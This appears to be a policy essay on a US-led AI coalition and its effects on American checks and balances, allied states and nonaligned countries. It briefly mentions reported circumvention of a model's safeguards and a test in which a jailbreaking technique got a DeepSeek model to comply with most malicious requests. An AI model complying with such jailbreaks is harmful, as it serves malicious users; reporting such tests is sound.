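| Equal AI for people facing the government | A proposal |
| Checks on AI companies | Some states require disclosure of safety plans and serious incidents |
| Models that refuse to help a coup | Left to developers |

Existing law is stronger in one respect than it appears in the table, because the Constitution already forbids much of what people fear, including unreasonable searches and punishment without trial. A president who staged a coup would be breaking the law whatever weapons he used. But somebody has to enforce constitutional rights, and Congress has not passed most of the proposals that deal directly with automated force.

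The checks on companies and the checks on government also conflict. If the president can force a company to remove every limit on its model, the company cannot check him, but if the company can refuse him anything, it has the unelected power Hegseth complained about. Congress could resolve much of this by writing the limits itself, so that the Pentagon would follow the public's rules rather than Anthropic's. Anthropic has created a trust to hold the company to its mission, but outsiders have little reason to treat a company's own trust as a substitute for law.

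### What secrecy and haste do to the checks

The NSA's phone records programme shows how long a democracy can take to correct a secret policy. The public learned how far it went in June 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents. Congress acted two years later, nearly 14 years after the collection began. Voters could not object to what they did not know about, and they found out because someone doing the work chose to tell them.

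AI could make such leaks rarer. If a surveillance programme needs five trusted people instead of thousands, far fewer people could do what Snowden did. A robot army likewise has no soldiers to object or to tell a newspaper what they have seen. An agency could record the AI's actions for outside inspectors to examine, but the agency would have to agree to this in advance.

The competition with China gives governments a good reason for secrecy. If foreign spies might steal a model's weights, only a few people should be able to reach them. Those few would then have the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear. Some security measures help with both problems, since they also stop a disloyal employee from tampering with a model. A government can also protect the weights from theft while letting judges, members of Congress and outside auditors test what the model will do.

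Judges are also more cautious when officials say the country is in danger. In April the Washington appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court did not want to manage how the military obtained vital AI technology "during an active military conflict". That is a sensible worry for judges who know little about warfare. But if rivalry with China lasts for decades, officials may be able to raise that worry at almost any time.

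Courts can block government measures quickly, but a final ruling can take much longer. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, a month after they began, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Her final ruling took another five months, even though the plaintiff was rich and the facts were largely agreed. Amodei warns that AI could help somebody take power very quickly or in secret, and a ruling that arrives five months later would then be of little use.

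A proponent could reply that falling behind would be worse, because a government level with or behind China in AI would have even more reason to claim an emergency and disregard the courts. This is a good argument for having some lead. But the Trump administration has rejected rules on AI while insisting that the United States is far ahead, so a longer lead will not by itself make a president more willing to accept oversight.

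### How much of the asymmetry survives

American democracy has declined, but the United States still starts from a much better position than China. It has competitive elections, independent judges and several rival AI companies, and people can criticise the government without going to prison. If both countries acquired automated armies tomorrow, a Chinese ruler could use one to preserve one-party rule, while an American president who wanted similar control would first have to overthrow a working democracy.

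But this is a difference in starting points, and it can disappear. Suppose an American government with an overwhelming lead has a 1 per cent chance each year of using it to entrench itself permanently. The risk is about 2 per cent over two years and nearly 40 per cent over 50. Amodei's temporary advantage could preserve most of the difference, but his "eternal 1991" would give every future president the same temptation. The true yearly risk could be well below 1 per cent, especially with good safeguards, but it would rise if each government left its successor more surveillance and fewer people able to refuse orders.

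The asymmetry is weaker still for people outside the United States. American voters can remove a president who spies on them, but they may re-elect one who bullies other countries. Foreigners' options would depend on Washington's permission no matter how well American democracy worked. If the lead became decisive, no other state could step in when American institutions failed.

Proponents of a democratic lead who rely on American institutions have good reason to want the missing safeguards in law before the lead grows much larger. A president now needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and companies, and so has some reason to accept limits in return. A president with an automated army would have much less reason to sign such limits into law.

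## What allied states gain and give up

Allied governments have no vote in American elections, but they control several things the United States needs to build AI. Under the plan for a democratic lead, they would use that control to hold China back in exchange for models, chips and protection. The value of this deal to them depends on how much say they would have in the coalition.

### A coalition or one country

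"Democracies lead" fits the chip supply chain, which runs through several allied countries, but not the models. American companies build all the frontier models, and Chinese developers now hold second place. The United States also has about three-quarters of the world's compute. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, told leaders that the group should produce "the second most capable AI" as well as the best, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026).

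Pax Silica, the coalition that Washington has built, also includes countries that are not democracies. It began in December 2025 as an American-led effort to secure technology supply chains. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration agreeing to act together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists the partners as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, the last two of which are hereditary monarchies.

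Taiwan and the Netherlands, which hold the two tightest bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, did not sign the declaration that day. An American official expected the Dutch to sign a week later with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The declaration aims in part to stop hostile actors from gaining "undue economic leverage over the participants", as quoted in The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). That clause does not cover leverage that one participant has over another.

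### Who depends on whom

The Dutch monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines is the best-known source of allied leverage, but other allies have leverage too. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japanese firms supply about 90% of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits. If any of these countries stopped exporting these products, American developers would run short of new chips, and American suppliers could not fully replace the lost supply for years.

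Allies would find it hard to carry out a threat to cut off supplies to the United States. ASML's San Diego plant makes the light source for its best machines, so Washington has leverage over the company. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection. American chip designers are among TSMC's biggest customers, so a cut-off would hurt Taiwan at least as quickly as it would hurt the designers.

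Japan's experience with South Korea is discouraging too. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened its licensing of three chemicals that Korean chipmakers needed. The Koreans kept their factories running and developed other sources, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

Europe depends on the United States for much of its computing. The research firm Synergy estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 per cent of the European cloud market, while European providers had about 15 per cent. Washington can cut off access to a model in an afternoon, whereas if the Netherlands stopped selling lithography machines, the shortage would grow over several years because chip factories could keep using the ones they have.

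Some of the allies' leverage is also moving to America. In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion while Trump was threatening tariffs on imported chips. Each new factory there makes American developers less vulnerable to a war over Taiwan and less dependent on Taiwan's goodwill.

### The terms of membership

Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, contains the most detailed terms that a proponent has offered to allies.

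| Subject | What a member would gain | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking equipment | Free exchange with other members | Sales to adversaries |
| AI risks | Shared testing methods and help against terrorists | Some freedom to set its own standards |
| Benefits of AI | Faster access, for example through joint approval of medicines | Some control over its own approvals |
| Defence | Help with cyberdefence, drones and intelligence | The cost of defending others |
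| Repression | Protection for its citizens | AI-powered mass repression, and autonomous weapons at home |

Amodei promises that members would keep full authority over their own affairs. But he calls the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, "a good first step". The bill would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China and put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That is roughly a quarter of its 2025 sales. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls before Washington applied its own to their companies.

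The Dutch government formally rejected the US MATCH Act in November (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). If Congress passes the bill, the Netherlands will no longer be free to set an export policy that differs from the one Washington wants.

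Amodei might reply that any alliance limits its members, and that a ban on selling to China cannot work if one of them ignores it. That's true, and a country could freely agree to such a ban. But it should also be able to refuse, and the bill would prevent that.

He doesn't name anyone who would judge whether members keep to the terms. He wants members to have safeguards like the ones he proposes for Americans, but Congress has not passed most of those, so the United States, which would lead the coalition, would not yet meet the terms itself.

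If the United States decided when a member was in breach, it could excuse itself and its friends. If the members voted instead, they would hesitate to suspend the United States, which has most of the compute and all the frontier models. The European Union has had a similar problem with much smaller members. It can suspend a government's voting rights only after all the others agree that there is a serious breach, and for years Hungary and Poland promised to block such a finding against each other.

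An independent tribunal would be fairer, but a powerful member can disable one. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body until, in December 2019, the body had too few judges to hear new cases. Outside inspectors who could publish their findings would be harder to stop. Their findings would also give allied governments grounds to withhold something of their own, such as a delivery of lithography machines.

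### The June block

On 12 June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it could withdraw permission to use American AI models. It ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most capable models. The order applied inside and outside the United States, even to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models running.

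Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable to the public with safeguards and given Mythos, with some of those safeguards removed, to a limited number of organisations. The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. CNN learned that Amazon had reported this (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

Anthropic said the method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find, and that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but more than 120 specialists also challenged the order in an open letter, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as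 the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Clubic reports that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including France, Germany, Japan, Australia and South Korea, lost access to Mythos. They had been using it to look for weaknesses in their computer systems. Some of them worked in health care, communications, power and water, according to Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*. The order made no distinction between these users and the Chinese armed forces.

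*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reports that Commerce first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "trusted" American organisations, in the last full week of June. Commerce lifted the controls completely on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring general access the next day. Foreign users went without the models for nearly three weeks.

### The lunch at Évian

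The G7 leaders met in Évian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the block was in force. At a working lunch on the last day, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition of democracies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed them. The proposals included shared safety tests, common technical standards and an American-led forum for evaluating models, according to The Bridge Chronicle's *Anthropic, Google DeepMind CEOs Call for US-Led AI Alliance at G7 Summit*.

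*Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada agreed but that the lunch produced nothing binding. All three executives run American developers that sell to the countries represented there, so they had commercial reasons to want the allies in the coalition.

Diplomats also discussed a scheme to exempt "trusted partners" from the ban, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*. These partners could have been countries or companies. The scheme would have made their access more predictable, but they would still have needed American permission.

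France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called the American order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, though he thought it good that Washington recognised the dangers of frontier models. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that he also warned that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could shut it off at any moment. That is probably the allies' best argument, because it appeals to American profits, but it isn't clear that it persuaded anyone. When the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the end of the block, he mentioned America's leadership in AI and two weeks of work with Anthropic, but not the allies.

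Britain had a similar experience in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US government review new models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, "because they're American companies" (quoted in Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). Anthropic then limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). The administration had changed its mind by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

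This was only a request, but it worked. It made little sense as a safety measure, since the institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, and a coalition that wanted caution would presumably want more testers.

### Align, build, pool or bargain

An ally that aligns fully with Washington gets protection and usually the best models, but it loses business in China and risks Chinese retaliation. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, over concerns about how its chief executive was running it. American officials had pressed for his removal. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, European carmakers ran short of simple chips within weeks, and the Dutch government suspended the takeover order in November. Alignment did not guarantee access to models, since the June block applied to Japan and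 Australia.

Several governments are paying for national capacity instead. Macron said France would put more money into its own AI industry to avoid being left behind if cooperation broke down. South Korea arranged in October 2025 for its government and companies to get more than 260,000 Nvidia chips. The European Commission plans up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Even the full European plan would be modest compared with the deal Anthropic announced in October 2025 for up to a million of Google's chips. All of these projects also depend on chips that American companies design.

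A simple example shows when a home-grown model is worth maintaining as insurance. Suppose the newest American models are worth 10 a year to an ally. Its own model is worth 5 and costs 1 a year to maintain, and the ally needs it only when the US government cuts off its access to the American ones.

| Who pays for the home-grown model | Share of the time cut off at which it pays, with no other fallback | The same, if a free published model is worth 4 |
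|---|---|---|
| One ally alone | Over 20% | Never |
| Five allies sharing the cost | Over 4% | Over 20% |

The June block lasted about 5 per cent of a year, so on these numbers five allies with no other fallback would just about have broken even. Allies can also fall back on good published models, which anyone can download. The best of these are only about half a year behind the frontier, though many are Chinese, which makes relying on them uncomfortable for an American ally. The example also leaves out a benefit, since Washington has less to gain by threatening a country that has a home-grown model to fall back on.

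A Canadian plan announced in June would help middle powers share the cost of developing an alternative to the big AI companies. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that the Anthropic episode showed a need to "build out and diversify" (Kelvin Chan, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, Associated Press, 2026). Airbus is an encouraging precedent for pooling, but its progress was slow. France and West Germany launched its first airliner in 1969, and the company did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. Partners in an AI project would also have to agree on where to put the data centres and who could switch off the model.

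Allies bargain most effectively by refusing to do something. The Dutch lose nothing directly by declining to adopt the MATCH Act's controls, so their refusal is believable. A threat to stop supplying American chipmakers would be less believable, because carrying it out would hurt the Dutch badly. Washington could still punish ASML, and it can press countries one at a time, so the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would be in a stronger position if they agreed on a joint response.

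Most allies would probably do best to keep buying American models, share the cost of a fallback, and resist new American rules together. A country that expects to need American troops soon is less able to do this.

### By right and by permission

An ally has an option by right if it can use that option without asking Washington. Some of these options are still expensive to use.

| Option | By right or by permission | What could take it away or make it costlier |
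|---|---|---|
| Regulating AI sold at home | By right | American tariffs, or developers leaving the market |
| Running published models on chips it owns | By right | Developers no longer publishing good ones |
| Withholding its own machines or materials | By right | Lost sales and lost protection |
| Selling chipmaking machines to China | Partly by permission | The MATCH Act |
| Training its own frontier model | By permission, in practice | Limits on American-designed chips |
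| Using the newest American models | By permission | Another order like the one in June |
| Testing unreleased American models | By permission | A request from the White House |
| Leaving the coalition | By right | Growing dependence on its models and defences |

A longer American lead would make the permissions matter more. Anthropic wants American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. If the best published models were still Chinese, an ally that lost access to American models would fall back one or two years instead of about half a year. Allies would therefore find it much harder to say no to Washington, even though their legal rights would be the same.

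## What choices remain for nonaligned and Global South states

A *nonaligned state* belongs to neither the US-led nor the China-led camp and tries to deal with both. Many are in the *Global South*, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America that often includes the rich Gulf monarchies. Allies such as the Netherlands and South Korea can threaten to withhold something American developers need, but few nonaligned states can. Under the plan for a democratic lead, nonaligned states would get some of AI's benefits in return for supporting the coalition.

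### What they start with

Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of Oxford University found in 2025 that only about 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of the centres that other organisations used for AI work. The figures below are mostly from 2025 and may already be too low for the Gulf and India.

| Region | Computing and cloud | Electricity | Skilled labour |
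|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Under 1% of the world's data-centre capacity; big American cloud sites only in South Africa | About 600 million people have none | Few AI specialists, many of them abroad |
| Latin America | About 1% of world AI investment; American cloud sites in Brazil, Chile and Mexico | Over half from renewable sources | Many programmers, often working for foreign firms |
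| The Gulf | Very large centres planned, with American chips | Cheap gas and solar power | Mostly foreign |
| India | About 38,000 AI chips in a subsidised national scheme | Mostly coal, with demand rising fast | One of the world's largest software workforces |

Financing is another obstacle. EnterpriseAM's *A consortium is forming to take an equity stake* (2026) describes a circular problem in Egypt, where a data-centre company needs customers to get a loan, a finished building to get customers, and a loan to put up the building. Egyptian banks can lend local currency for construction, but the company must pay for imported equipment in dollars.

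### Atoms for Peace

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei loosely compared his offer to other countries with Atoms for Peace, an American programme that began with President Eisenhower's 1953 speech at the United Nations. Aschenbrenner made the same comparison and gave more specific terms. The inner alliance would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with countries outside it and promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them. In return, those countries would give up any superintelligence projects of their own and accept safety rules.

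Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. The agency opened in 1957, but its pool of fuel stayed small. The United States worked mainly through separate agreements with about 40 countries. It published research that had been secret, trained foreign scientists and supplied research reactors to more than 20 countries. The recipients promised to use the reactors peacefully and let inspectors check them, and they usually depended on American fuel.

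The programme did not deliver the cheap electricity many had hoped for. South Africa still has Africa's only working nuclear power station. Egypt got a small research reactor from the Soviet Union in 1961, but its first nuclear power station is still being built by Russia.

Comparisons between AI and Atoms for Peace tend to leave out that Moscow responded with offers of its own, and that countries could accept help from both sides. Having a second supplier helped India keep its electricity. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for a power station at Tarapur for 30 years. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Congress passed a law that led Washington to stop the deliveries, and France took over in the early 1980s.

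Atoms for Peace also required less of its recipients than Aschenbrenner's proposal would. They promised not to make bombs with American help, but they could keep developing their own nuclear technology, and the programme taught them how. This helped some of them towards weapons, which is a good reason to require more this time. But a country that gives up the ability to develop advanced AI would find it much harder to replace a supplier that cut it off.

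### When an offer adds an option

Suppose a country's best arrangement outside the coalition is worth 5 to it, and the coalition offers terms worth 7. The country joins and gains 2. The coalition could also get the country to join while offering less, by cutting it off from other suppliers until staying outside was worth only 2 and then offering terms worth 3. The country would still join, but it would be 2 worse off than if the coalition had left it alone.

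Amodei wants staying outside the coalition to become less attractive. That can happen without any country losing an option, since outsiders fall behind whenever members get a better model and share it among themselves. But a coalition that punishes a country for buying elsewhere does take an option away. An offer that looks generous at first can also close options later if the country comes to run its hospitals and tax office on a system it can't replace.

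### American policy since January 2025

The Biden administration's chip export rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could buy advanced chips with few limits, while China, Russia and about 20 other countries could buy none. Every other country, including India, Brazil, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could import about 50,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027. A government could double its limit by signing an agreement with Washington. Approved cloud companies could exceed these limits, but American ones could put no more than 7 per cent of their computing power in any one middle-tier country.

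A limit of 50,000 chips would have mattered a great deal to the United Arab Emirates, which wanted several hundred thousand a year, but hardly at all to Egypt, whose government has been considering buying about 2,000.

When the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, it also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export law, because Huawei had probably used American technology to make them. The first version of the warning covered use anywhere in the world. On the same day, then, Washington freed middle-tier countries from a limit on American chips and threatened them over the main alternative. The Cairo Review predicted a new rule requiring agreements with individual governments and checks on customers. In the Gulf, Washington has in effect made such agreements without a new rule.

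In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export complete American packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, with government help on financing. One stated aim was to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. A complete package suits a government with few engineers, but its parts are harder to replace individually. The programme may therefore reduce dependence on China largely by increasing dependence on the United States.

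### What China offers

Chinese companies have been selling digital systems to these countries for years. Huawei equipped a national data centre that Senegal opened in 2021 and opened a public cloud site in Cairo in 2024. Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, reports dozens of agreements between Chinese technology companies and Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates since 2018. Many concerned surveillance or city management. The largest with a published value was a joint venture worth $206 million, far smaller than American AI deals in the Gulf.

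China's more important offer is probably its downloadable models. Egypt Independent's *The US wants the world to pick a side on AI* (2026), an analysis by CNN, reports that the share of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from under 15 per cent to over 54 per cent in a year. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, so this share overstates how much everyone else uses Chinese models. Kumari cites data showing that several Chinese models could handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks that one measurement firm tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. That would be good enough for a lot of work in a poor country.

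Like an ally, a country that runs such a model on its own machines can keep using it without anyone's permission, though the model will lose value as better ones appear.

Anthropic warns that Chinese models are less safe, citing a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models. But criminals can download the model whether or not their government uses it, so a developing country would gain little protection by refusing Chinese models.

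China has also founded an international organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, including Russia, Brazil, Cuba, 10 African countries and 12 Asian ones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Vietnam, Tanzania, Togo and Iran among the later signatories. No G7 or European Union country has joined, according to The Business Times' *Waico*.

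RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technology among WAICO's aims. In November China became the first of the 38 founding members to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*. WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance when SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* appeared, so members still don't know how much say they will have. Its headquarters will be in Shanghai, and a member that disliked Chinese policy might find WAICO no easier to influence than Amodei's coalition, though so far WAICO seems to ask much less of its members.

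### Egypt

In August 2026 Huawei bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government within 12 months. It offered 1,408 of its best Ascend chips for training models and 600 more for running them, according to Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*. Together the chips would be about as capable as a few hundred top Nvidia processors, but the sale would be the first confirmed export of Ascend chips.

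The centres would have had military and surveillance uses. 최's *중화웨이, 이집트에 최첨단 AI 칩 2천개 공급 제안* reports that Huawei and its partner iFlytek, a Chinese company under American sanctions, proposed using Egypt's population database to recognise people and vehicles. American officials warned that anyone using Huawei's AI chips without their approval could face legal penalties. The officials also asked Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft to prepare a rival bid. elDiarioAR's *El frente secreto de la IA* found no public record that the three companies had agreed or that Egypt had received a formal American offer.

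Xi Jinping arrived in Cairo on 1 September and left without signing a concrete AI agreement. A week later Vodafone, Cassava Technologies and the Egyptian company Elsewedy Electric agreed to build an AI data centre using Nvidia technology. The Times of Israel's *Egypt to build $1b AI data center with Nvidia tech* puts the cost at $200 million over three years for a first phase of 20 megawatts, and $1 billion for an eventual 200 megawatts. *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre* (Williams, 2026) reports that Cassava will operate the centre and manage the relationship with Nvidia.

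Lee treats this as a victory for Washington, and it may be one, but none of the three builders is American, and there is no report that Egypt has rejected Huawei's bid. Cassava also named Egypt as a future site in March 2025, well before Huawei made its offer, so we can't credit the whole project to the rivalry.

The announced price also looks low. An Egyptian developer told EnterpriseAM that a 20-megawatt AI centre costs at least $600 million. In Riyadh, the construction contract alone for the first 16 megawatts of a new centre is worth about $200 million, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain’s buildout picks up an Egyptian-Indian crew* (2026). Egypt's $200 million may therefore cover the building and its power supply but few of the chips.

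Egypt has only 15 to 20 megawatts of data-centre capacity to fall back on. Companies have announced projects that would bring this to 400 or 500, but have committed to only about 20. Telecompaper's *Egypt signs USD 400 mln data centre deal with Hassan Allam* reports that one local firm has a licence for a centre costing $400 million in its first phase. Egypt also gets about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid, according to AGC Communication News' *EGITTO. Il Cairo è il terreno di scontro tra USA e Cina*, so refusing Washington could cost it more than the data centre is worth.

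Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hendy, has called absolute digital sovereignty unrealistic for any country, according to iAfrica's *Egypt Plans Up to Seven ‘Mega Data Centres’, Targets Exports by 2030*. The Egyptian commentator Mohamed Askar accepts that Egypt can't make all its own chips, but he wants it to learn enough to run the systems and change suppliers. He argues that if a foreign company still updates the chips, manages the software and trains the staff, Egypt has imported a data centre without gaining sovereignty.

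### India

India hosted the first global AI summit held in the Global South, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on spreading AI's benefits. Both rivals could endorse it partly because its commitments were voluntary. During the summit India also joined the US-led Pax Silica, so it is less nonaligned on chips than on diplomacy.

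India had other choices. Foreign companies want its market and engineers, and in October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion investment in an Indian AI centre. The Indian developer Sarvam has trained its own models for Indian languages. India keeps many Chinese companies out, mainly because of a border dispute, but in January 2025 it said it would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. Local hosting lets a country use a Chinese model without trusting a Chinese company with its data.

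India has also faced American pressure over issues unrelated to AI. In August 2025 Trump raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 per cent, including 25 percentage points imposed because India was buying Russian oil. Narendra Modi, the prime minister, went to China that month for the first time in seven years. His visit reminded Washington that India could improve relations with Beijing, though India did not change sides.

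### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has gained more from the competition than any other state in this group. The Emirati AI company G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. In May 2025 Trump and the Emirati president announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use 5 gigawatts, 25 times the full planned size of the Egyptian centre. A preliminary deal reportedly allowed imports of up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and most of the rest to American companies operating in the Emirates. The Emirates also agreed to match its investment in the campus with investment in American data centres.

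The Commerce Department made G42 wait until November 2025 for permission to buy up to 35,000 top Nvidia chips, and attached security and reporting conditions. It gave Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, the same allowance. Humain has since partnered with American companies, including Amazon on a $5 billion project and xAI on a 500-megawatt site. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that the United States relaxed curbs on chips for the Emirates after the country's support in the conflict with Iran. If the two are connected, access to chips was partly a reward for foreign policy.

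The United Arab Emirates got a great deal in return for giving up Chinese hardware, but it would now find it hard to reverse that choice quickly. It has kept more freedom to choose which AI models it uses. In September 2025, an Emirati university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model they built on a Chinese model published by Alibaba.

### Brazil

Brazil has been able to join both an AI organization with China and one with the United States. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) lists it among WAICO's founders. It also belongs to the AI partnership described in OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, as do the United States and most of the G7.

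In July 2025 Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on many Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of his ally, the former president Jair Bolsonaro. Brazil's supreme court still convicted Bolsonaro of plotting a coup. In November Trump exempted Brazilian coffee and beef, partly because American food prices were high. Brazil could resist the pressure because it has a large economy and sells much more to China than to the United States.

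Brazil would find it hard to cope with a cut-off of AI services. It has plenty of renewable electricity and has offered tax breaks for data centres, but it still runs many of its digital services from abroad, and its new centres will need foreign chips.

| Country | What it could refuse | Where it could switch | What it could build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | An exclusive deal, at some risk to American aid | To Huawei, at the risk of American penalties; to downloaded models | Buildings and power lines, and a few small centres |
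| India | Many American demands, thanks to its market | Among American cloud companies; to downloaded models | Mid-sized models in Indian languages |
| United Arab Emirates | Little that Washington ties to chip licences | To Chinese models quickly; to Chinese hardware slowly | Huge centres and good models, with American chips |
| Brazil | Political demands, as it did in 2025 | Among American and Chinese companies | Centres with clean power, and smaller models |

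All four are large or rich. Togo or Dominica could refuse much less, and running downloaded models on rented machines is probably the most useful thing either could do alone.

### At the United Nations

A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, had not taken part in any of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance. Developing countries have therefore pressed for the UN to deal with AI, since every country has a vote in the General Assembly.

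In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. In July it adopted a Chinese one on helping developing countries build their AI capabilities. Both passed without a vote, and many governments sponsored both. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI governance, with the first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted for them and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

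The vote shows how few governments share Washington's hostility to UN involvement, but the panel can only advise. Kumari concludes that the countries with the best models, computing capacity and chips will have the most influence on the rules, whoever attends the meetings. In Kigali in April 2025, about 50 African governments backed a more practical measure, a $60 billion African AI fund, but they still have to find most of the money.

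Ryan points out that the developing world appears only once in Amodei's June essay, as a recipient of benefits the coalition might choose to distribute. He wants the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks to help set testing standards, and he wants a body wider than any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems. This would give those states some say over dangers they can't escape by staying nonaligned. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born researcher, made a broader criticism in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), arguing that imported AI often fits African societies badly and leaves them dependent on the foreign companies that own it. Her objection would apply equally to Chinese companies such as Huawei and American ones such as Microsoft.

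At WAICO's first summit, Iran demanded affordable and non-discriminatory access to models and computing power for every country, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran is under heavy American sanctions, so it would obviously benefit, but many countries that have no dispute with the United States want the same access.

### Whether rivalry gives them bargaining power

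The Brazilian political scientist Matias Spektor argued in *In Defense of the Fence Sitters* (2023) that developing countries hedge between great powers to keep their freedom of manoeuvre. Hedging could be valuable in AI too.

Suppose an American data centre is worth 10 to a country, a Chinese one is worth 7, and having neither is worth 1. Either data centre costs 4 to supply. The supplier makes political demands as well as charging money.

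| Offers available | Most the American supplier can charge | What the country keeps |
|---|---|---|
| American only | 9 | 1 |
| American, and Chinese at cost | 7 | 3 |
| American, and Chinese with a subsidy of 2 | 5 | 5 |

The country buys the American centre in every case, but how good a deal it gets depends on the Chinese offer. If a longer American lead made the Chinese centre worth only 5, the country would keep 3 in the last row instead of 5. It would still have some bargaining power, because a supplier that is a year or two behind can be useful. A ban on using Chinese chips would do more damage, because it would put the country back in the first row.

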